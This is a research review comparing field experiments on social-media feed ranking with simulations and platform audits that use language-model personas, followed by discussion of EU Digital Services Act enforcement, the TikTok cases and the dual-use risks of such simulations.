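During the 2020 US election campaign, academics worked with Meta to change what people saw on Facebook and Instagram, and they published the results in 2023. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and, in a separate experiment, removed reshared posts. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation, as *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* recounts.

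Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, note that the chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less. A simulation of that experiment should therefore show different content, lower engagement and no change in attitudes.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. About half of each group had to switch feeds.

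The table shows effects in standard deviations, relative to people who kept their existing feed. An asterisk marks effects significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| View that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
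| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All these political attitudes combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25% called the investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Democrats' views hardly changed, so most of the change came from Republicans and independents.

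Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two columns to changes in whom people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, and people who had newly switched to it began to follow more of them. People keep following these accounts when the algorithm is switched off. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not. This could also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where the experimenters only switched an algorithm off.

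The explanation is plausible but not proven. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that also affect how they react to the algorithm. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones, such as a desire for control.

A simulation could test the explanation more directly. Researchers would first run the algorithm until the simulated users had built up lists of accounts they follow, and then switch it off. In a second version, they would also reset the lists then, which few real participants would accept. If switching off the algorithm changed attitudes only when the lists were also reset, the lists would explain the asymmetry. Larooij and Törnberg compared a newest-first feed with their base platform, but they started every run from scratch, so their comparison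 applies to a platform that never had the engagement ranking, not one that drops it after years of use.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues left X's algorithm running but changed the position of hostile political posts. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed, and a language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four features counted as hostile.

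The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension left the feed alone for the first three. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants. In a parallel experiment it inserted extra ones, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives these figures, with 95% intervals in brackets:

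| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, final survey | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, questions in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, questions in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

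The scales for warmth and anger run from 0 to 100. The effect on anger no longer appeared in the final survey, and nobody knows whether the effect on warmth lasts, as Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*.

Adding and removing hostile posts changed exposure by very different amounts, but warmth moved by about the same amount in each case. Per percentage point of exposure, adding hostile posts had between four and five times the effect of removing them. The intervals are too wide for that ratio to be reliable, but the results don't support the assumption that the effect is proportional to the change in exposure.

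The result from Piccardi's team could be consistent with the earlier one from Meta, although a commentator for Science Media Centre Spain thought the two appeared to contradict each other. Piccardi's team changed only the posts they expected to do harm, whereas a chronological feed replaces posts of every kind, and some of the replacements may be just as hostile.

### Five rules for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* is the largest of the independent experiments. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the feeds of people using Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. The 9,386 participants saw either their usual feeds or feeds that followed one of five new rules, each applied on all three platforms at once.

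Averaged over the five rules, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by 1.5 degrees, because participants warmed to the other party and cooled towards their own. An index that also covers willingness to be friends with the other side fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Two rules each had a significant effect on the index. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones (0.042), and the other added news from reliable outlets of varied politics (0.044). The diverse-approval rule, which is closest to the bridging feed of Törnberg and colleagues, did not have a significant effect.

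The evidence for the average effect is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The effect is significant at the 5% level, but it was one of ten main outcomes and would probably not remain significant after a Holm correction. However, the estimates for all five rules are in the same direction. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* compares its effect of 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. These figures are less comparable than they look, because the first is a change in the gap between two ratings and the second is a change in only one of them.

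Changes of one or two degrees are hard to simulate accurately. The full personas that Michailidis and colleagues tested exaggerated the warmth gap by 15 degrees, ten times the effect of using a new feed for six months.

The simulations with the most striking results have also mostly measured different outcomes from the field experiments. The study by Törnberg and colleagues, for example, measured the share of comments that crossed party lines. No comparable figure exists for people under a bridging rule, because the field experiments concentrated on warmth, attitudes and time spent. The tone of simulated comments may well improve while people's warmth hardly changes, and the two results would not contradict each other.

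### A few users or everyone

Even when they measure the same outcomes, simulations and experiments usually estimate different effects, because the experiments changed only a few people's feeds and most simulations change everyone's.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 4% of a user's posts are hostile to begin with, and that reading hostile posts adds to this half of their share in the user's feed. The old ranking rule shows hostile posts 1.2 times as often as people write them, and the new one 0.6 times as often. If W is the share of hostile posts in the whole network, then

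hostile share under the old rule = 0.04 + 0.6W

hostile share under the new rule = 0.04 + 0.3W

When everyone has the old rule, W = 0.04 + 0.6W, so W is 10%. The table shows what happens as more users get the new rule.

| Users with the new rule | Hostile posts by users with the new rule | Hostile posts by users with the old rule | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tiny fraction | 7.0% | 10.0% | 3.0 points |
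| Half | 6.2% | 8.4% | 2.2 points |
| All | 5.7% | – | 4.3 points, against the original 10% |

An experiment that changed a few people's feeds would show an effect of 3.0 points, and a simulation that changed every feed would show 4.3. A researcher might conclude that the simulated users overreact, although in this example they behave exactly like people. Conversely, if simulated users respond too weakly, changing every feed could produce an effect of 3.0 points, and the simulation would appear to match the experiment.

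Researchers can fix this by simulating the experiment itself. They start with a network under the old rule, give the new rule to a few randomly chosen users, and compare them with the rest. In a network of 500, five treated users are 1% of the population. Repeating the simulation 250 times with different treated users would give 1,250 in total, about as many people as took part in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. A version that needs less computation records the posts from one run, then reruns one user at a time with a reordered feed, since one person's posts hardly affect a large network.

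It makes sense to give every simulated user the new rule only after the small trial matches the human one. The difference between the two simulations is then an estimate of what happens when everyone's writing changes. A match in the small trial does not confirm this estimate, because the estimate depends on how users respond to one another over many rounds. Checking it would take an experiment that applies the treatment to people's contacts, like the one at LinkedIn, or a platform-wide change.

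*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* acknowledges that its design cannot show these wider effects. It predicts that they would strengthen the result, because less polarised users pass on less polarising material, and politicians and journalists would adapt to what the feed rewards. That is a reasonable guess, and a simulation could at least show how large the extra effect would be under stated assumptions.

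### Adding news to simulated feeds

Li and colleagues avoid the mismatch for a different reason. Their simulated users read only recorded posts, so none can affect another's feed. Each is therefore in the same position as a lone participant in a field experiment.

The aim was to find out how a platform could get people to pay more attention to reliable news. Li and colleagues created 15,000 simulated users with GPT-4o-mini and dropped those who never reacted to anything, which left 13,835. Each user had a name, an age, a gender and a level of education, but no political views. In each of 20 rounds, the user received 40 real posts from X and could like, comment, repost or follow. The control feed contained about one news post in every two rounds. In the other four conditions, news posts replaced some of the ordinary ones:

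| Condition | News posts inserted per feed | Reactions to news per round | News as a share of all reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts | Two, in random places | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts | Four, in random places | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Celebrity | The same two, under the name of a celebrity | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Top placement | The same two, in first and third place | 1.618 | 40.8% |

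These are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between users. All four changes had significant effects, which were similar across users' ages, genders and education levels.

The celebrity condition worked mainly through reposts and follows. Some of its effect may come from the prompt, which told the simulated users that they might see posts from famous celebrities marked as verified. The news posts in this condition carried that mark.

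### The comparison with YouTube

Li and colleagues compared their results with an experiment by Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), who nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news. Treated participants watched 1.01 more news videos per active day than the control group. Simulated users reacted to news 0.200 more times per round with two added posts, and 0.336 more times with four. Both studies found an increase, but the sizes can't be compared because one is measured per day on YouTube and the other per round of 40 posts.

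To compare the sizes of the effects, Li and colleagues divided each effect by its dose. The dose is how many percentage points the share of news rose among the items people were offered, and the effect is how much it rose among the items they watched or reacted to.

| | YouTube experiment | Two news posts | Four news posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of news offered, control | 6.31% | 1.29% | 1.29% |
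| Share of news offered, treated | 18.30% | 6.22% | 11.15% |
| Dose | 11.99 | 4.93 | 9.86 |
| Effect | 16.29 | 6.55 | 10.98 |
| Effect divided by dose | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

With two posts, for example, each extra percentage point of news in the feed goes with 1.33 extra points of news among the reactions (6.55/4.93), compared with 1.36 on YouTube (16.29/11.99). With four posts, the figure is 1.11 (10.98/9.86). Li and colleagues describe the efficiencies as closely aligned.

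The agreement is less impressive when the results are compared with those of a simulated user who picks posts at random without reading them. If news rises from 1% to 6% of the feed, it also rises from 1% to 6% of that user's reactions, so the ratio is exactly 1. Li and colleagues' result for four posts is closer to this random user's than to that of the people on YouTube. Their result for two posts is much closer to the people's, but they give no margins of error for the ratios, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is noise.

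The human ratio also depends on how one measures the dose. Yu, Haroon and colleagues reported a difference of 8.73 points in the share of news recommended. Li and colleagues recalculated it as 11.99 points from the same data, so that it would cover the same people and days as the effect. That is a sensible reason, but the original figure would give a human ratio of 16.29/8.73 = 1.87, and the simulated ratios would fall short of it by 29% and 41%.

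Dividing by the dose assumes that the effect grows in proportion to it. Doubling the number of added posts in the simulation lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.11, which suggests that it doesn't. On YouTube, people who watch news also get more of it recommended, so part of the dose may result from the viewing it is supposed to explain. This doesn't happen in the simulation, where every feed is a new random draw.

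The comparison gives some confidence that adding news to a feed increases attention to news. The YouTube experiment changed how much news people were offered, so it does not test the other two changes, which were moving the same amount of news to the top of the feed and presenting it under a celebrity's name. Li and colleagues say that their validation covers only the added-news conditions and that they know of no comparable human study of the others.

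### Why the effect of top placement is doubtful

Placing two news posts at the top of the feed had by far the largest effect, drawing about seven times as many reactions as placing the same posts at random. This result also depends more than the others on how a language model processes a feed.

In the control condition, 70% of all reactions went to the first three of the 40 posts. Users reacted to 85% of the ordinary posts in first place and to only 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower. Content mattered little by comparison, since ordinary posts in first place drew an average of 0.99 reactions and news posts 0.94. Putting news at the top was therefore bound to increase reactions to it, and the same would presumably be true of almost any other kind of post.

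People also favour the top of a list, but probably much less. In the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, each headline got 1.09 times as much attention as the one below it. If the same rate applied to 40 posts, the first three would get

(1 − 1.09⁻³) / (1 − 1.09⁻⁴⁰) ≈ 24%

of the attention, about a third of the simulated figure. Moving two posts from random places to first and third would then roughly triple the reactions to them instead of multiplying them by seven. The estimate comes from people choosing one headline out of ten, and attention may fall faster when someone scrolls through a long feed on a phone. It still shows how far the size of the effect depends on a habit that people and language models need not share.

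Li and colleagues suspect the same, since language models use some parts of a long text more than others. They recommend separating a post's rank in the feed from its place in the prompt. One way would be to number the posts by rank and list them in random order. If reactions followed the numbers, the model would be responding to rank. If they followed the order of the text instead, the effect would be weak evidence of how people react to rank.

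This problem affects the other conditions less because their news posts appeared in random positions. The comparison between two and four added posts is therefore more credible than the comparison between added news and top placement, which would interest a platform most.

### People among simulated users

Researchers can also put people among simulated users rather than compare the two. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) recruited 122 people to spend ten minutes on a small platform resembling X. Each participant was the only person among 30 simulated users who had been debating universal basic income. All the participants had volunteered for an experiment, whereas simulated accounts that researchers place on X itself also reach people who have not.

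The experiment had six versions, with about 20 people in each. The debate was either polarised or moderate, and the recommended posts were either balanced or 70% on one side. Participants then rated the debate on five-point scales.

| | Polarised debate | Moderate debate |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived polarisation | 4.46 | 3.35 |
| Perceived emotionality | 3.58 | 2.44 |
| Perceived uncertainty among the users | 2.07 | 2.90 |
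| Comments written per participant | 0.28 | 0.77 |

All four differences are significant. Neither the tone of the debate nor the slant of the recommendations significantly affected people's own opinions, although opinions fell most (by 0.41 points) among those who saw a polarised debate with mostly hostile posts about basic income.

The first three rows mainly confirm that the manipulation worked. Donkers and Ziegler had instructed simulated users with strong opinions to write with more certainty and emotion, and the participants noticed. The drop in comments is more interesting, because nobody had instructed the participants. It suggests that a heated debate may put moderate people off joining in, but the averages are low and the evidence correspondingly thin. (The figures for participants' activity also imply 137 people, not 122, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

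This middle route removes one large source of error. Real people do the reading and reacting, so the results do not depend on how well a language model imitates them, and the researcher still controls everything they see. But the study did not recreate conversation. The simulated users wrote nothing new while a participant was on the platform, so a person who commented never got an answer. Participants could not influence one another either. The design therefore cannot measure a feed's effect on a whole network any better than a field experiment can.

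A version with live replies could provide human data that researchers badly need to check their simulations. Researchers could show participants hostile and civil comments in random order and record how often they answer each kind, how rude their answers are, and whether they come back after a reply. They could then check whether their simulated users behave the same way before running simulations in which hundreds of them interact. A ten-minute session with strangers is a poor guide to how people behave among friends over years, but it would still be better than having no human data for comparison.

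### Predictions published before the results

All these comparisons came after the human results were known. A researcher who knows the answer can adjust the prompts, choose among several outcomes or redefine the dose until the simulation fits, even without intending to mislead. The YouTube experiment had four authors, two of whom also worked on the simulation that Li and colleagues compared with it. Another problem is that the language model's training data may have included a published experiment.

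Li and colleagues therefore propose using a simulation to make predictions first and running the human experiment afterwards. D'Ignazi and colleagues came close to this with fixed rules when they estimated their users' habits in one experiment and tested the model in another. For a study of ranking with language-model users, a convincing test would meet these conditions:

- The researchers publish the predictions and the full simulation before anyone has seen the human outcomes.
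- The simulation treats the same share of users as the experiment, with the same dose, and asks them the same questions.
- Each prediction is a range, and the researchers state which results would count as a failure.
- The predictions compete with simple alternatives, such as no effect, users who react at random, and forecasts by experts.
- The experiment covers several rules, including at least one that the simulation expects to do nothing.

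The human experiment also has to be precise enough to prove a prediction wrong. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down, the interval for the effect on warmth ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Simulated predictions of half a degree and four degrees would both have fallen within it. Narrowing the margin of error from about two degrees to half a degree would take about 11,000 people instead of 727.

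Researchers can practise on experiments that have already been run. Piccardi and colleagues have made their survey answers and analysis code public, so a team could tune its simulated users on the people whose feeds showed fewer hostile posts, and then try to predict the results for those whose feeds showed more. The results in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* would be hard to match by luck, because its ranking rules reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit by 0.37 and 0.20 minutes a day but increased it on X by 0.32. Success on either test would justify the expense of a new experiment, with predictions recorded in advance. Preferably, it would take place just before a platform changes its rule for everybody, so that the researchers could predict the effects of both the small trial and the full change.

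## Simulated accounts on live platforms, regulation and misuse

In the simulations described so far, researchers invent both the users and the ranking rule. In an audit with simulated accounts, the users are still programs, but they log in to a real platform, whose algorithm decides what they see. Platforms rarely disclose this network rule r in full, but researchers don't have to guess it because they can measure its effects from the feeds the accounts receive.

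### From scripted viewers to personas

Researchers call simulated accounts on live platforms sock puppets. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), scripts use a platform as a person would, while researchers record and compare the recommendations.

Early audits of YouTube used simple scripts. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) trained each account by having it watch videos of one political ideology, then recorded the videos on the account's homepage and followed the chain of "up next" recommendations from a chosen starting video. This tested whether the recommendations were ideologically biased and whether the videos became more radical along the chain. An account that watches only one side's videos is unusual, however, because most people with the same politics also watch videos on other subjects, such as football and recipes.

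*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used accounts that logged in to Twitter twice a day around the 2022 US midterm elections and collected the first 50 posts from both the algorithmic and the chronological feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites two other Twitter audits. One found that the algorithmic feed showed more niche partisan accounts, and the other found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors.

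Language models can replace the scripts. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), a model reads information about each video, such as its description and transcript, and predicts how an account with a given stance would react.

### One audit, step by step

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 such accounts on X. Their audit had four steps:

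1. *Create matched accounts.* The researchers wrote 14 personas, combining traits such as age, gender and education from US census data with one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. Each persona got 80 accounts.
2. *Fix the behaviour.* GPT-4o received the same persona prompt for all 80 accounts. For each post it chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.
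3. *Change one attribute.* Twenty of the 80 accounts kept the persona's own details. Another 20 had a different location, 20 a different age and 20 a different gender. The prompt stayed the same, so only what X could see had changed.
4. *Compare the feeds.* The researchers measured what share of the posts each account received was, for example, toxic or political.

The effect of an attribute is

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

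where Y is the measured share, E is the average over accounts, s₁ and s₀ are two values of the attribute, and π is the fixed behaviour. A comparison of real people aged 25 and 55 cannot isolate this effect, because the two groups also like and follow different things.

The audit ran from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Each account was supposed to browse for about ten minutes eight times a day, half in the algorithmic "For You" feed and half in the chronological "Following" feed. The accounts recorded over 200,000 exposures, or about 180 each. That is roughly one per planned session, so many sessions were probably cut short or never took place. X temporarily locked some accounts, though Morosini and colleagues found no sign that this affected some groups more than others.

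### What the algorithm amplified

Amplification is the percentage by which a kind of post is more common in the For You feed than in the Following feed. An asterisk marks results whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Share of For You feed | Amplification | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2%* | +18.1%* | +8.7%* |
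| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3%* | +22.3%* | +24.5%* |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0%* |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2%* | +80.3%* | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3%* | +36.9%* | +25.8%* |
| By authors with many followers | 64.5% | 66.7% | +3.4% | −11.0%* | +38.4%* |

Toxic posts had the highest amplification, but their share of the feed rose by only 1.5 percentage points because they were rare to begin with. The share of political posts rose by 5.4 points. Similarly, the gap in amplification between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts may not mean that they saw different amounts of toxicity. If the Following feeds of right-leaning accounts already contained more toxic posts, those accounts could have seen as much toxicity as the others without any amplification.

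The algorithm amplified right-leaning posts about equally for both groups. Morosini and colleagues take this as evidence against simple personalisation, since a feed matched to users' views would have favoured left-leaning posts for left-leaning accounts. But the audit began on the day Donald Trump won the election. If his supporters' posts were drawing more reactions than usual that month, an engagement ranking would have promoted them to everyone without any built-in preference for the right.

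The comparison also combines ranking with filtering, because the For You feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The chronological Following feed isn't a neutral baseline either, because each account chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. The 80 accounts of each persona behave so similarly that the effective sample for comparing left with right is closer to 14 personas than to 1,120 accounts. The researchers allowed for this by resampling whole personas when they calculated the intervals.

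### Age, gender and location

Morosini and colleagues tested whether age, gender and location changed the difference between the two feeds, measured as the algorithmic feed's share of each type of content minus the other feed's, in percentage points. Averaged over all personas, these attributes had almost no detectable effect. Two of 18 estimates were significant at the 5% level, where chance would produce about one. The difference in toxic content was 0.80 points higher for accounts with an older age, and the difference in polarising content was 1.60 points lower for those with a more urban location. Neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The estimates are also too imprecise to show that the true average effects are zero. For example, the interval for the effect of a male profile on political posts ran from −1.45 to 3.25 points.

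The results for separate personas varied more. Of 252 estimates, 26 were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and some pointed in opposite directions. For all six kinds of post, joint tests rejected the hypothesis that the attributes had no effect on any persona. An average near zero can therefore hide differences in how a platform treats some groups. Morosini and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory because it had only 20 accounts per persona and condition, and it doesn't reliably show which groups are treated differently.

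The null results for gender and location may also have occurred because X did not identify those traits. Users give their date of birth at registration, but X would have to infer gender from the display name and location from the IP address. The researchers could not check whether it does.

### What an audit leaves out

Simulated users can be useful in an audit without being perfect copies of people. If GPT-4o likes too many posts, it does so in every group, and Morosini and colleagues argue that this bias cancels out when they compare groups. The bias cancels out only if it adds the same amount to each group. Even if a persona's way of reacting stays fixed, two accounts that receive different posts will like different things, and X will then send them posts that differ even more. If GPT-4o reacts more strongly than a person would, the groups may drift further apart than real users would.

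The accounts were also new, and X may rely more on a stated age when it has three weeks of a user's likes than when it has ten years.

An audit cannot show how a feed affects its readers. GPT-4o has no opinions for X to change, and its persona does not change over the 24 days. Evidence about readers has to come from experiments on people, such as the one in which turning on X's algorithm changed participants' political attitudes. An audit also covers only the rules a platform already uses. A few hundred accounts that never post cannot show what users across a whole network would write under another rule.

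Researchers can use feeds recorded in an audit to build a first version of the feed error score that Münker and colleagues ask for. They could also fit a simulation's ranking rule to those feeds before changing it.

### What the Digital Services Act asks

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets special duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU (*Between Search and Platform*, 2026). According to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), these companies must assess four kinds of systemic risk every year, and independent auditors examine their work. One of the four covers negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security. The companies must consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to each risk, then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce it. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026)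 notes that the European Commission's 2024 election guidelines mention ranking posts lower if fact-checkers have found them false.

The DSA covers "foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones. Foreseeing the effect of a ranking rule means comparing it with a rule that is not in use, and simulations can make this comparison. However, *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) notes that the DSA does not specify how companies should carry out their assessments or which indicators they should use. Guidance on civic discourse is especially limited, which *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) attributes to disagreement among member states about platforms' responsibility for political speech.

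The think tank interface recommends breaking an abstract risk into scenarios that each name the people affected, the harm and the part of the platform involved. For civic discourse, a scenario might be that women standing for local office get more hostile replies when the platform ranks comments by engagement. Researchers could test this scenario with recorded threads, an audit or a simulation, whereas "negative effects on civic discourse" is too vague to test.

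Article 40 of the DSA gives vetted researchers access to platforms' data for studying systemic risks. The most useful data for simulations would be records of which posts each user saw. But *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) warns that the breadth of systemic risks can make data requests difficult.

In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to public data, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). Two months later it fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing such access. In July 2026 it accepted X's proposed remedies for the infringements behind the fine, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

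### Simulations as evidence in late 2026

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) listed the evidence as TikTok's risk reports, internal data and answers to questions, along with scientific research and interviews with experts. The Commission's published findings on TikTok do not mention any simulated population.

The Commission did test TikTok's feed itself for its next major case. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that the For You feed draws users into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness and body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos. An official said that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Because the Commission keeps its methods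 secret to prevent platforms from gaming them, outsiders do not know whether it used simulated accounts. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026), and the Commission has yet to make a final decision.

That case is about mental health, not public debate. The Commission opened a separate investigation into TikTok's handling of elections and civic discourse in December 2024, after the first round of Romania's presidential election, but none of the Commission's five preliminary findings against TikTok concerns elections. Outside groups have tried to investigate the subject themselves. ISD, a research organisation, used manually operated accounts on TikTok to look for uneven amplification of political content before the German election of February 2025.

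Platforms' own evidence can be weak. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examined TikTok's 2025 risk report. TikTok tries to break up runs of similar videos that follow its rules, but it supported its estimate of the remaining risk with the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. That number doesn't measure whether users still get runs of videos on the same theme, which an audit could count directly.

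The Commission now wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly, though Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) notes that the Commission has not said how. Morosini and colleagues suggest that platforms could try out new algorithms on simulated users before release, and that regulators could run standard groups of accounts to check compliance. But a platform that tests its own algorithm can choose the personas and prompts, and small changes in these can create or remove an effect. If a regulator publishes its standard accounts, a platform could learn to recognise them and give them a milder feed. Testing might work if the regulator published its measures and error rates but kept the accounts secret, and let an independent auditor rerun the test.

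An audit is also stronger evidence than a simulated population, because an audit tests the real feed with a simulated reader, while a simulated population models both. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), which uses simulated participants to test a tool for public consultations, gives the general caveat: "agent behaviour is a model of constituent behaviour, not evidence about it." A simulated population is therefore more useful to a regulator for choosing which rules to test in experiments than for proving that a company has broken the law.

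### Using the same tools to inflame a debate

Münker and colleagues describe social network simulation as a dual-use technology. The findings can help a platform improve the quality of debate, but they can also help someone spread one-sided propaganda, misleading information or manipulative advertising. In their formal model, a researcher who wants a calmer network looks for the rule r that minimises q, the measure of hostility, while someone who wants more hostility can use the same simulated users and code to find the rule that maximises it.

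A program can favour one side without anyone having bad intentions. In the PolicySim study, the program's goal was to encourage polite contact, but it also shifted the population's average stance. Someone who wanted that shift could make it the goal.

The danger a simulation adds depends on who has it. A platform can already get better data by testing feeds on real users, but outside auditors might notice those tests, and a simulation lets it try feeds in private. People outside the company cannot change the ranking rule, but they can use simulated users to find out which messages are likely to spread under it. The low realism of current simulations offers some protection, since a feed tuned on language models may fail with people, but someone who wants to cause trouble can still try several candidates from the simulation on real people and keep whichever works.

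Audit accounts carry a similar risk. Morosini and colleagues made their accounts pause like people and connect from plausible locations to avoid suspension, and a propaganda campaign could use the same methods. The researchers' accounts only reacted to existing posts and never wrote any, which limited their effect on other users.

Researchers who search for a ranking rule should report its effect on each side's visibility and on average opinion, even when neither was the goal. They can publish the comparison of rules without releasing a ready-made tool that searches for the most divisive one. Regular audits by outsiders could detect a feed that has begun to favour one side, but only after its release.

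### Copying people to prove realism

Münker and colleagues also raise the problem that the ordinary users whose replies they collected from X had posted in public but had not agreed to let a model learn to write like them. Such a model could produce convincing posts that its users attribute to the real person. Invented personas would avoid this, but Münker and colleagues argue that researchers can prove a simulation realistic only with data from real individuals. They add that an invented persona that passes a test against such data is again a close replica of a real user.

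They chose to publish only aggregated statistics and to withhold the dataset and the fitted models, which protects the users but makes the study harder to replicate. (Another part of the paper still promises to release the datasets after acceptance.)

The argument is strongest for simulations of particular individuals. Most questions about ranking concern groups, such as whether strong partisans answer hostile posts more often than other people do. Answering these questions requires real data, but not a model of any one person. In the follow-up study by Schwager and colleagues, the user's history added little to the measured realism of fine-tuned models. This weakens a reply that Münker and colleagues could make, that a personalised feed depends on differences between individuals, which group averages conceal.

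Researchers can also ask users for consent. Thousands of people have installed browser extensions for experiments on their feeds, and some might also donate their posting histories. But volunteers may differ from other users, and a donated thread also includes posts by people who argued with the volunteer and may not have consented.

Researchers could also keep the real data and the models fitted to it on a secure system, test the method there, and publish only the error scores and a simulation with invented personas. The DSA's rules on data access could give vetted researchers a legal route to such data, but that would not amount to the users' consent. A realistic persona does not seem to be a replica of a real user in this case, because it can behave like thousands of people without being traceable to any one of them, and impersonation requires a particular victim. Researchers would still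 have to check that the model does not repeat anyone's sentences, and that no persona comes from a group so small that its members are recognisable.

Morosini and colleagues avoided most of the problem by building their personas from population statistics, because their audit needed the personas to behave consistently but did not need proof that they resembled anyone. The audit still collected real people's words, because the accounts recorded the text and author name of every post they saw.
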